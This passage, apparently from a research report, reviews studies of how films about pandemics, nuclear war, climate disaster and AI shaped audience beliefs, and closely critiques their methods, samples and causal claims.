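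Viewers were similarly generous when they judged the film's effect on themselves, which people evidently find hard to do. When asked directly, 40% said it had made them more careful about washing their hands, covering coughs, staying home when ill and not touching their faces. The matched comparison supported only the claim about hand washing. Viewers also rated their preparedness for a pandemic at 4.05 out of 10 before the film and 5.3 after it, but they gave both ratings after seeing it, perhaps years later.

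Viewers were less likely than non-viewers to think it important to fund quarantine centres and vaccine research, the opposite of what the film's makers wanted. Support was still very high overall, with average ratings of 8.8 and 8.9 out of 10. Blakley and Shin suspected that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which became major news in the United States in late July 2014, had affected the answers. They added two questions about it in August, and 45% of those who answered said that Ebola had made them more afraid of a pandemic. But both groups were living through the same news, so Ebola can explain the difference only if it affected non-viewers more.

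### How far to trust the matching

The sample is an obvious weakness. Participant Media, which co-financed *Contagion*, paid for the study and recruited the respondents through its newsletter, websites and social media accounts. The Lear Center designed and released the research independently, so the funding may not have affected the results. The recruitment is a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the viewers were women, nearly two-thirds had finished college, and all but two had seen another of the company's films. 94% said that a film could have a moderate or large effect on individual attitudes. These viewers watch films to learn from them, and people who came to see the cast might have learned less.

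The choice of matching characteristics is a subtler problem. The final model used eight, including worry about pandemics, having heard about pandemics in conversation, and having watched a video from the film's publicity campaign. Blakley and Shin measured all of these in 2014, after viewers had seen the film. If *Contagion* made people worry, and worry made them wash their hands, then matching people by worry removes part of the film's effect.

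Suppose 100 viewers and 100 non-viewers were alike before the film, with 20 in each group worried about pandemics. The film then worries another 30 viewers. If 60% of worried people and 20% of the rest wash their hands often, 40 viewers do so (30 of the 50 worried and 10 of the other 50), compared with 28 non-viewers. The film has caused 12 extra people to wash their hands often. But if a researcher pairs worried viewers with worried non-viewers, and unworried with unworried, the difference disappears. The real survey matched on a combined score, so its matching would have removed less of the difference.

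The same difficulty arises with conversations. The study matched participants partly on whether they had heard about pandemics in conversation, but one of its outcomes was whether they talked to friends and family about viruses.

Matching on worry might also help explain the result on funding. A person who never saw *Contagion* but is as worried as someone who did must have another reason to worry, perhaps a job in a hospital or a close interest in the news from West Africa. Such people may care more than most about quarantine centres. Viewers whose worry came from a film would seem less supportive than them, even if the film had not reduced their support. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is at least as good as the one about Ebola.

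Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results as a whole. Blakley and Shin report about 14 matched comparisons, seven of which showed statistically significant differences. If the film had no effect and the groups were otherwise alike, chance would produce fewer than one significant difference on average at the usual 5% threshold. But Blakley and Shin do not report how large the differences were, and a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter.

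Blakley and Shin concede that matching is a correlational method that "does not allow for causal inferences", and that this was the smallest sample they had ever used it on. Yet they also write that watching the film "increased the odds" of washing hands, which is a causal claim. The film probably taught some of this audience a few facts about viruses, but the evidence that it changed their behavior is weaker.

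### Film fans in a real pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers see whether people who had watched pandemics on screen coped better with a real one. For *Pandemic practice* (2020), Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues recruited 322 Americans in April 2020 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 310 for their main analysis. They hypothesized that frightening films let people practice handling both the situation and their own fear at little risk.

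The researchers asked people how much they liked various genres and how many pandemic films they had seen. They also wrote a 13-item resilience questionnaire that separately measured distress, such as anxiety or poor sleep, and "positive resilience", such as finding things to enjoy. Other statements measured how prepared people felt.

Horror fans reported less distress than other people. Fans of what Scrivner and colleagues call "prepper" genres (films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse) also reported less distress, and they felt better prepared. People who had seen several pandemic films felt more prepared than those who had seen none. The analyses controlled for age, sex, income and broad personality traits.

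The effects were small. The figures that Scrivner and colleagues report imply that liking prepper films accounted for only about 2% of the variation in preparedness that their other measures left unexplained. Some of the coverage also overstated the results. Nautilus published Scrivner's own account of the study under the headline *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic*. In the article, Scrivner explains that horror fans were less distressed than others but no better at having positive experiences.

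Participants also rated their own preparedness, so the study can't distinguish people who were prepared from people who only felt prepared because they had seen a lot of zombie films. One statement in the survey was about using what people had learned from films or novels to deal with COVID-19, but Scrivner and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it was too close to their hypothesis. They accept that the study is correlational. Calm people may enjoy frightening films more, and people who like planning for disasters may also like watching films about them.

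The pandemic also changed how people saw the films. In *Catharsis Through Cinema*, an interview study of Italians who watched films and series about contagion during COVID-19, some participants had come across one by chance on television or online. Some of them hoped to understand what was happening, without expecting to learn anything useful. One, Francesca, said some scenes seemed to be exactly what she was living through. She thought it was "obviously the whole context in real life" that made the film seem realistic. If seeming realistic makes a film more persuasive, as Bahk's results hint, *Contagion* may have affected its audience differently in 2020 than in 2011. Surveys taken during a pandemic are also hard to interpret, because people were learning many of the same things from real events and from the film.

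### Speed and growth

None of these studies measured beliefs about how fast an epidemic unfolds or how it grows. Bahk measured beliefs about control over health. The *ER* survey covered vaccination, isolation and conversation. Blakley and Shin tested general knowledge of viruses, and Scrivner and colleagues asked about distress, enjoyment and preparedness. The finding closest to the mechanism of harm was that more *Contagion* viewers knew that viruses mutate.

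These studies provide no evidence that films like *Outbreak* make people expect every epidemic to arrive within days, though the films may well do so. Nor do they provide evidence that *Contagion* corrects this mistake. *Contagion* would have been an ideal film to test because in one scene an investigator explains the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, to a room of puzzled officials. Blakley and Shin could have asked viewers how many people would be infected after several rounds of transmission if each patient infected two others, and compared their answers with those of the matched non-viewers.

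## What nuclear war and climate disaster films did to beliefs, and for how long

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. The date was public weeks ahead, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast. They have rarely done this with a film about AI.

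The film brought few recruits to the campaign for a "nuclear freeze", a halt by both superpowers to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, though campaigners had hoped it would bring many. It also didn't cause the widespread hysteria that supporters of nuclear deterrence had predicted. Crisis hotlines stayed largely quiet, though many news reports led with distraught viewers even when they went on to describe as many calm ones.

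### A huge audience and little change in opinion

As Powell describes it in a master's thesis on nuclear despair, the film spends its first hour or so following ordinary people around Lawrence, Kansas, as news bulletins report a worsening crisis. Missiles then leave the local silos, and viewers learn that the Soviet ones will arrive in about 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a real missile. The bombs fall in a three-minute sequence, and the survivors get sicker over the rest of the film. A closing message warns that a real attack would probably be worse.

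Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it aired. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war, and it started no new movement. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Many people had expected the film to damage his arms policy.

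Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found support for the freeze unchanged. It may be the same survey, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. He also cites a poll reported in *Time* magazine, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, because polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten, though about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it. Most people in 1983 already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Reagan said roughly the same in response to *The Day After*, although he later wrote that the film had depressed him.

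Viewers also heard the administration's rebuttal. Powell describes a White House plan from 9 November that included talking points for officials and friendly columnists. ABC followed the film with a live discussion, which opened with Secretary of State George Shultz defending the administration's policy. The White House and ABC had arranged the discussion together, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, by a child of the executive who conceived the film. The rally effect may therefore have come as much from the administration's response as from the film.

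Still, the same thing happened with a series of the opposite politics. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, about a Soviet takeover of the United States, and William Adams, who had worked on the 1983 survey, polled people before and after. A column from the American think tank EPPC (1987) gives some of his figures. Before the series, 45% of the sample thought the country spent too much on its military and 15% thought it spent too little. Among those who watched, the figures afterwards were 42% and 15%.

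### What the opinion polls missed

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) came to a different conclusion in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* and again afterwards, and asked more about nuclear war itself than about government policy. They found substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war and how probable they considered it. People's expectations of surviving one and their desire to do so also fell substantially, and they felt less able to help prevent a war.

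Many of these changes appeared in viewers and non-viewers alike, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the weeks of publicity. If they are right, comparing the two groups would badly understate the film's effect. For example, if the film and its publicity lowered viewers' estimates of their chance of survival by 12 percentage points, and the publicity alone lowered non-viewers' estimates by 10, the comparison would show a difference of only 2 points.

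This may also explain part of the disagreement with Crossen and colleagues, whose "before" interviews took place on the evening of the broadcast, when the publicity had already had its effect. But a longer gap between surveys also gives other news more time to affect the answers, as with the *ER* episode on smallpox. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in West Germany that autumn, and arms talks had stalled, so some of the gloom Schofield and Pavelchak recorded could have come from the news.

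It is also hard to say whether the film made viewers too pessimistic. Thomas Jones, a Pentagon official, had claimed that everyone could survive a nuclear war, given enough shovels to dig shelters. Anyone who believed him and then lowered their estimate of the chance of survival after the film came closer to what the evidence supported. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who sat on ABC's panel that evening, argued that even a modest exchange could cause a "nuclear winter" and threaten the human species. Other scientists replied in 1986 that the cooling would be more like a "nuclear fall", which would seriously harm farming but probably not end humanity. A viewer who came away certain of extinction was therefore probably too pessimistic.

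The drop in people's sense of control resembles what Bahk found with *Outbreak*. Even so, respondents, and viewers especially, were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, though they may not have acted on those intentions. On the ABC panel, the presenter, Ted Koppel, twice asked Shultz what ordinary citizens could do, and Shultz's only suggestion was that they could support the president's policies.

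People who already had firm views seem to have interpreted the film to fit those views. Overpeck describes two families interviewed by a television news programme, one in favour of deterrence and one in favour of the freeze. Both thought the film opposed deterrence, but the pro-deterrence family dismissed it as propaganda, while the other welcomed it as a slap in the face for the complacent. Two families are weak evidence, but if their reaction was common, pollsters would expect to find almost no change on average.

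### A new ice age in a few days

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows climate change, normally a slow danger, causing disaster within days. Global warming shuts down the Atlantic current that carries heat north, and tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, the sea floods Manhattan and storms freeze people where they stand. The hero, a climate scientist, first tells politicians that such a shift might be 100 or 1,000 years away, and later admits that he was wrong.

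In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) checked 13 of the film's claims against the science and politics of the time. They judged several true, including that humans are changing the climate and that the polar ice caps will melt. They called a shutdown of the current contested but possible. They judged a new ice age very improbable or false, and the sudden temperature drops of 150°F false.

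The three researchers questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities before and after the film. Beforehand, most people pictured climate change as a slow, steady rise in temperature, with its dangers far off in time and place. The film instead showed sudden cooling, with dangers close at hand. Afterward, viewers rated climate change as less probable than before, but they were more willing to act on it or to ask politicians to.

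In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) found a similar split among 300 people in Norwich, England, who filled in a questionnaire before the film and again straight after it. Viewers became more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to do something. But they became less convinced that climate change would bring extreme events. They also had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction, and Lowe and colleagues add that the public lacked information about what it could do.

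These surveys have no control group, but only a couple of hours separated the two sets of answers, so little besides the film could have changed people's minds. The questionnaire itself might have affected their answers, though, because people who answer the same questions twice in an evening can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some will give the answer they think they should. To guard against this, Lowe and colleagues asked about climate alongside AIDS, terrorism and poverty, and said they were from the local university without mentioning that they worked at a climate research centre.

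Surveys of ticket-buyers cannot show how a film would affect people who would never buy a ticket. Comparing viewers with non-viewers has the same problem as the *Contagion* survey, because people choose what they watch. A Big Think column gives the example of *The Passion of the Christ*, which very few non-religious people went to see. The problem applies to the American study by Leiserowitz (2004), *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*. The State of SIE, a publication on entertainment with a social purpose, presents the study's data as a comparison between moviegoers and non-watchers.

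### Why an implausible speed can lower belief in a real danger

Some American researchers hypothesized that the film would shift the public's idea of climate change from gradual, linear warming to something abrupt and non-linear, according to a grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding. In this report's terms, that would change beliefs about both speed and growth. The German results suggest an obstacle, since viewers may notice how quickly the climate changes in the film and refuse to believe it.

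Refusing to believe the film's version is reasonable. The trouble starts if viewers also become less sure of the slower danger behind it. As with the robot hunters in *The Terminator*, ruling out one unlikely version of a danger should barely lower belief in the danger itself. The exact adjustment is:

P(danger, once the film's version is ruled out) = (P(danger) − P(film's version)) ÷ (1 − P(film's version))

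The drop is much larger if the film's version makes up most of a person's idea of the danger. Suppose someone is 80% sure that serious climate change is coming, and the film's version accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points. Ruling it out would lower their confidence to 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%. A famous film could cause this larger drop by becoming most of what people think of when they hear about the danger.

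Confusion about the science could have the same result. A viewer who knows that people do not freeze solid in seconds, but doesn't know whether ice caps are melting, may decide that the whole film is nonsense and reject the true claim along with the false one. Viewers may also misjudge the timing because, as Lowe and colleagues note, scientists may use "abrupt" on a geological timescale, while ordinary people take it in its everyday sense. Someone who expects the ice within weeks may conclude after a year without it that the scientists were wrong.

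Neither survey tested these explanations against each other, and the Germans may also have interpreted the question differently after the film. Before it, "climate change" probably meant gradual warming to most of them. Afterwards, some may have taken it to mean the sudden freeze in the film and reasonably judged that less likely. Their answers would then have changed without any change in their beliefs. If their belief in ordinary climate change did fall, that was a distortion, because the film moved them away from well-established evidence. The Norwich result is harder to classify because scientists disagreed so much about abrupt climate change that several experts in one exercise declined to estimate its likelihood.

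Implausible speed is a good candidate for why belief in the danger fell after *The Day After Tomorrow*, but other things can lower belief in a danger too. In the *Time* poll on *The Day After*, more respondents also thought nuclear war unlikely after watching, even though the speed of the missiles was plausible. Perhaps the film convinced people that no leader would be mad enough to start such a war.

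People can become more worried about a disaster while thinking it less likely, because worry also depends on how bad they expect the outcome to be. Someone who lowers the chance of a disaster from 50% to 40%, and doubles their estimate of the damage, should expect 60% more harm than before (0.4 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6). A film with this effect would look like a success for climate campaigners if a survey measured only worry, but a failure if it measured only perceived probability.

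### How long the effects lasted

There is little evidence on how long these effects lasted. Crossen and colleagues stopped collecting data on the night of the broadcast. Lowe and colleagues invited their Norwich filmgoers to discussion groups a month after they saw the film, but discussion groups are better suited to learning how people reason than to measuring how far an effect has faded.

Reusswig and colleagues telephoned 149 of their 1,118 cinemagoers (13%) about four weeks after the film. People who agree to a second interview are likely to be more interested than those who don't. With 149 people, any percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so only a large change would stand out. The study also had no comparison group of people who had not seen the film, so it could not show whether a change came from the film's effect wearing off or from news coverage dying down.

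Six months after *The Day After* aired, the *New York Times* reported a discussion with high school students from the New York and Chicago areas. One, about to vote for the first time, said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor and that the film "had something to do with that". Another said he and his friends thought the film was a flop and had stopped talking about it within days. These are anecdotes, and the first student may have been interested in the issue even without the film.

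The best estimate of how quickly a film's effect on opinion fades still comes from Adkins and Castle's experiment with *The Rainmaker*, where a little over 60% of the change remained after two weeks. That estimate may not apply to famous films, because people see them more than once. When *The Day After Tomorrow* came out, a typical film made only about a quarter of its earnings in cinemas, and the DVD followed within five months. A film that people rewatch, quote and see in news photographs could sustain a belief long after the effect of a single viewing would have faded.

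### Stories that make violence easier to justify

Most of this research measures whether people think a danger is likely or worry about it. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) studied which responses people find acceptable. Across three experiments, they found that dystopian stories, a genre that includes *The Hunger Games*, made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action.

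They found no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although critics of the genre usually complain that they do. Schofield and Pavelchak, by contrast, recorded helplessness in viewers of *The Day After*. The plots may explain the difference, since heroes in dystopian fiction often fight back against a cruel government, while the people of Lawrence can only wait for the missiles. But the two studies are 29 years apart and used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

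Saying that violence could be justified is very different from committing it. The result still matters here because a survey about the probability of a catastrophe would not detect it. A film can change viewers' beliefs about what people are justified in doing to stop a danger without changing their estimate of the danger.

### What carries over to AI

A film can draw an enormous audience without changing opinion much, even in the week when it is most talked about. A frightening film can also raise concern about a danger while lowering belief in it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to warn the public with a thriller. Both lessons probably apply to films about AI, as does the problem of publicity reaching people who never watch the film.

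Other results depended on what people already knew. By 1983 nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and Americans had been arguing about them for nearly four decades. Scientists had been measuring climate change for decades, and the German cinemagoers already had a rough idea of its pace, so they could reject an ice age that arrived in a few days. Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so viewers of a film about AI have to judge the film's timing by whether it feels plausible.

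That could make films about AI more influential than these two were. Adkins and Castle found that a film changed opinions least on the question people had argued about most, and hardly anyone has argued about AI takeoff for as long as Americans had argued about the bomb. Dismissing a film's scenario could also be a mistake. The Germans were right to doubt that the climate could flip within days, but some AI researchers believe that a takeoff could be very fast. A viewer who dismisses a fast takeoff because it looks like something from a film would be reasoning as the Germans did, but without measurements to support the conclusion.

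## Whether films about machines change attitudes to AI

Researchers questioned people before and after *The Day After*, but they have rarely done this for films about AI. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, reviewed English-language research up to 2025 on science fiction, AI and robots. He found few experiments and a lack of long-term studies. Most of the research also predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it measured attitudes to a technology that few participants had knowingly used.

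### One film, randomly assigned

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports the best-designed test of a whole film, though the film was a gentle one. Students were randomly assigned to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who claims to be building a time machine, and has no robots. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of humanlike robots that help the elderly, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later. The analysis covers 56 people.

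*Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer idea of robots like the one in the film, by 1.00 points on a five-point scale. The difference was still 0.97 points at the second survey, so it faded much less than the effect of *The Rainmaker* on opinions about insurers.

The film did not clearly make students more willing to use a robot. Its viewers were 0.16 points more willing than the others, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Appel and colleagues nevertheless report a significant indirect effect, which comes from multiplying three links in a chain:

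indirect effect = (film → clearer idea) × (clearer idea → better fit with principles) × (better fit → willingness) = 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between students' answers, and a student who already likes the thought of a robot carer may answer all three sets of questions favourably. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of the robot may also put some people off, which would explain how the links could be positive without a clear overall effect. They add that the sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect.

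The students reported how clear the idea felt, but nobody checked whether it was accurate. They may have formed a vivid picture of a robot that no company could build. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a frightening film might have affected acceptance differently.

People may also be less likely to learn facts from science fiction than from realistic fiction. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories with ordinary settings. If that holds for films, viewers may discount what a character says about computers in the year 2100 more than what a doctor says about smallpox in *ER*.

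An Indian study that Pintér describes shows why a comparison group matters. Kumar and Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But Kumar and Rukmini did not report what the students thought beforehand, so the films may have made no difference.

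### Pictures, labels and reminders

Other experiments don't show a film but use material that might bring one to mind. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that combined text with pictures. The text presented AI either as a tool of social progress or as a Pandora's box of dangers. Some participants saw harmless helper robots, while others saw menacing characters such as Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*. Support for AI was highest among people who read about progress and saw the helpers, and lowest among those who read about dangers and saw the villains.

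This gives some support to Javorsky's complaint about Terminator pictures in news articles. But the effect of the pictures depended on the text beside them, and the gap between the best and worst combinations reflects both picture and text. A Terminator picture above a positive article about medical scans might do less harm than she fears.

Labels seem to matter less. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Critics accuse the campaigners of borrowing a phrase from films to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens, which she described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Half read a question about letting machines choose targets, worded in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read a version about "lethal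 robots". In a second question, about a campaign for a ban, she compared the terms "autonomous weapons" and "killer robots".

The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% of Americans strongly opposed such weapons, and a majority supported a ban campaign under either name. But with 500 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points. The label could also have frightened some people and made others take the subject less seriously, so that the two effects cancelled out. Carpenter had considered both possibilities before she ran the test.

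People's views on these weapons can still shift with the argument they hear. In a 2016 reply on Duck of Minerva, Michael Horowitz reported that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. A military reason for building a weapon gives people something to weigh that a new name for it doesn't.

Young and Carpenter also tested whether a reminder of science fiction would affect opinion. According to their summary for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, which primed them to think about films, and half answered it afterwards. YouGov ran the survey in 2013. It appears to be the same survey Carpenter used for her label test, in which case the two results would not be independent.

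Answering the film questions first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but only the most devoted viewers were even more opposed when they answered the film questions first.

Because the order of the questions was random, the extra opposition among primed fans is evidence that the reminder affected them. This fits the availability heuristic, since a reminder can only bring back scenes that someone remembers. But people were not randomly assigned to be science fiction fans, so the difference between fans and everyone else could have another cause. Fans are also a small part of the sample of 1,000, which makes any estimate for them less certain.

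Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This could be because the content of films affects opinion, or because gloomier people prefer gloomier films. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without believing that machines will rebel, for example because a machine cannot be held responsible for a war crime.

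In early 2026 an idea from science fiction came partly true with the launch of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, exchange messages. In an experiment reported in the preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either such networks or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as a greater threat to humanity's existence. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the difference, and general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern.

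Neither article was fiction, so the experiment cannot show what a film would do. The comparison article may also have reassured its readers, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a plot in which machines communicate secretly can frighten people when they read it as news.

### People who watch more robot films

The strongest design for a survey of viewing habits is a panel, in which researchers question the same people more than once. Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative American panel from 2020 to test whether watching science fiction predicted later changes in support for AI.

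Watching films about machines did not change attitudes to AI on its own. Pintér reports that fans who followed technology news became more supportive, while fans who often discussed technology with others became less supportive. A panel study at least shows that the viewing came before the change in opinion, though a third factor could still affect both.

Brewer and colleagues also asked people to describe AI in their own words. Thirteen per cent spoke of dangers running out of control, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% spoke of social progress. News stories over the same months used the theme of progress more often (55%) than that of dangers running out of control (33%), so people's worries didn't simply mirror the news. Films may have supplied some of those worries, but people may also remember bad news better than good.

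Individual surveys have produced contradictory results. Liang and Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015, and about 26% reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. According to Pintér, people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid, even after adjustment for demographic differences.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Seeing each of three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, was weakly linked to warmer attitudes. None of the films with threatening robots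 had a significant link in either direction.

Riek and colleagues had an atypical sample. They recruited 132 participants at a London event where people dress up, explore a warehouse and watch a film whose title the organisers keep secret. These participants filled in the questionnaire before entering a room with a robot that mimicked their faces. Anyone who found robots repellent could have stayed in another room. The other 155 participants answered online after seeing notices on a university bulletin board, Facebook and other sites.

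People's existing tastes can decide what they watch or which study they join, which is called self-selection. Riek and colleagues concede that science fiction fans may already be interested in technology. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are technology enthusiasts, and that 30 of them have seen many robot films, compared with 10 of the other 50. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of the rest like robots, regardless of what they have watched, then 28 of the 40 frequent viewers like robots (70%), compared with 32 of the 60 others (53%). A survey would find this gap of 17 points even though the films had changed nobody's mind.

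If anxious people tend to like frightening films, that could explain Liang and Lee's result. A love of gadgets could not, because it would make fans less afraid. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since one measured attitudes to robots, including dealing with them in person, and the other measured fear of autonomous machines. Someone can enjoy talking to a robot and still not want it to run the power grid.

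For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. They asked separately where people got their information about AI and whether they thought entertainment portrayed it realistically, two questions that most surveys combine. People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Overall, 228 respondents (19%) believed this.

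Whether people found the portrayals realistic mattered more. Those who did had nearly four times the odds of saying they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. They also had 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic rather than pessimistic about AI's future, even though films about AI are famous for their villains.

Nader and colleagues report that these people also had 1.3 times the odds of believing in a takeover, but this result is weak. In their data, 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic believed in a takeover (24%), compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). Chance could easily produce a gap that size. The statistical significance they report may depend on people who took neither side on whether the portrayals were realistic.

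This appears to be the University of Texas study behind Scientific American's claim about the influence of entertainment. But someone may find a film about a robot companion realistic because they already expect to have one.

### Asking people what influenced them

Asking people whether films affected their views is easier than measuring the effect, but less reliable. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 151 computer science and humanities students at the Central University of Jammu in India. Of these students, 67.5% said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. They were hopeful about AI in healthcare and automation, and worried about misuse and loss of control.

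The 67.5% figure reflects what the students believe about themselves. To answer accurately, they would need to know what they would think of AI had they never seen a science fiction film, which nobody can observe. Asking about films also brings films to mind, and a student who has seen *The Matrix* and has a view on AI may assume that the film shaped the view. The *Contagion* survey shows that such answers can mislead, because many viewers credited the film with changes that the matched comparison did not find.

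People may also fail to notice an influence. Vicsek and Pinter report that only eight of their 60 Budapest students said science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight brought it up themselves during the interview. People can therefore cite examples from a source they say didn't influence them, although mentioning a film doesn't prove that it did.

Negi and colleagues recommend studies that follow people over time. Even a single survey would be more informative if researchers asked about viewing and beliefs separately, then looked for a connection themselves.

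### The imagination gap

The Budapest interviews are more useful for studying how people use films when they think about the future. The students were aged 19 to 23, and three-quarters said they did not like science fiction. The first round took place before ChatGPT appeared and the second afterward. Each interview lasted between half an hour and an hour.

Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting, most readily when they imagined a very bad future. They described uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by naming *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. Some knew the plots only through jokes and conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said.

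The students found it harder to imagine good futures than bad ones. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous work, but most gave short, general answers, and only a few mentioned films. The most common theme was an easier life, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Apart from better appliances, their good futures looked much like the present, without the social upheaval of their bad ones.

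Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap, meaning people can describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely. They attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories for people to draw on. More than half the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, and these students generally said there were more portrayals of it. One explained that a world where everyone is satisfied offers less drama.

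People might describe bad futures more vividly than good ones even if they had never seen a film, because a disaster has a sequence of events and a happy routine does not. Most people could tell a longer story about a car crash than about an uneventful drive to work. To test whether films or this difference explains the vividness, researchers could ask the same questions about a technology with few famous films, or give some participants a detailed hopeful story first and see whether they then describe good futures more vividly.

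Most students expected only milder versions of the problems shown in the films. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Many thought the darkest scenarios were 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

A danger is easy to ignore when people think it is two centuries away. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people may also dismiss a real problem because it resembles a film plot, as may have happened with *The Day After Tomorrow*. But the students' comments do not show how often this happens, and 60 students from one city cannot represent the wider public.

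### Fear or shorthand

Many people who work on AI or weapons think films directly affect public fear. An article by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. He is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" and wonders whether people would fear such machines without the films.

Kitzinger disagrees. She and Emma Hughes ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Pintér recounts that participants often referred to science fiction, but ironically, critically, or as a quick way to convey a value they already held. Someone who compares a technology to *Terminator*, for example, may just mean that they don't trust the people in charge of it.

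Kitzinger also argues that scientists can avoid answering the public's objections by blaming films for the public's fears. On this account, the belief that films cause fear persists partly because it is convenient for people who want to build the technology.

Scharre's observation does not help to decide between these views, since we would expect people to talk about *Terminator* under either. If people stopped mentioning the film, the direct view implies that some of the fear should fade too, while Kitzinger's view implies that people would express the same concern in other words.

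Carpenter's label test comes close to this, and its result favours Kitzinger. Other parts of Carpenter's survey point the same way. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition to autonomous weapons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was highest among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, who are not obviously the people most likely to mistake fiction for fact. Carpenter also points out that fictional armed robots vary widely and don't always try to destroy humanity. She suspects that the uprising story gets so much attention because people were already uneasy about machines that kill.

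Dropping the words "killer robots" from one question does not remove the effect of decades of films. If cultivation, the gradual effect of long-term media exposure, had already made most Americans wary of armed machines, both halves of Carpenter's sample would be wary, and she would find no difference between them. Focus groups are also biased towards ironic responses, because few people want to tell a room of strangers that a film frightened them.

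For the general public, the shorthand view currently fits the evidence better. But films may directly affect a minority, since Young and Carpenter's reminder affected their most devoted viewers, and Liang and Lee found fear among frequent viewers. The two views are also partly compatible. If people refer to the same few films whenever they discuss AI, the conversation can turn towards rebellion even when nobody in it expects machines to rebel.

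### Using AI instead of watching it

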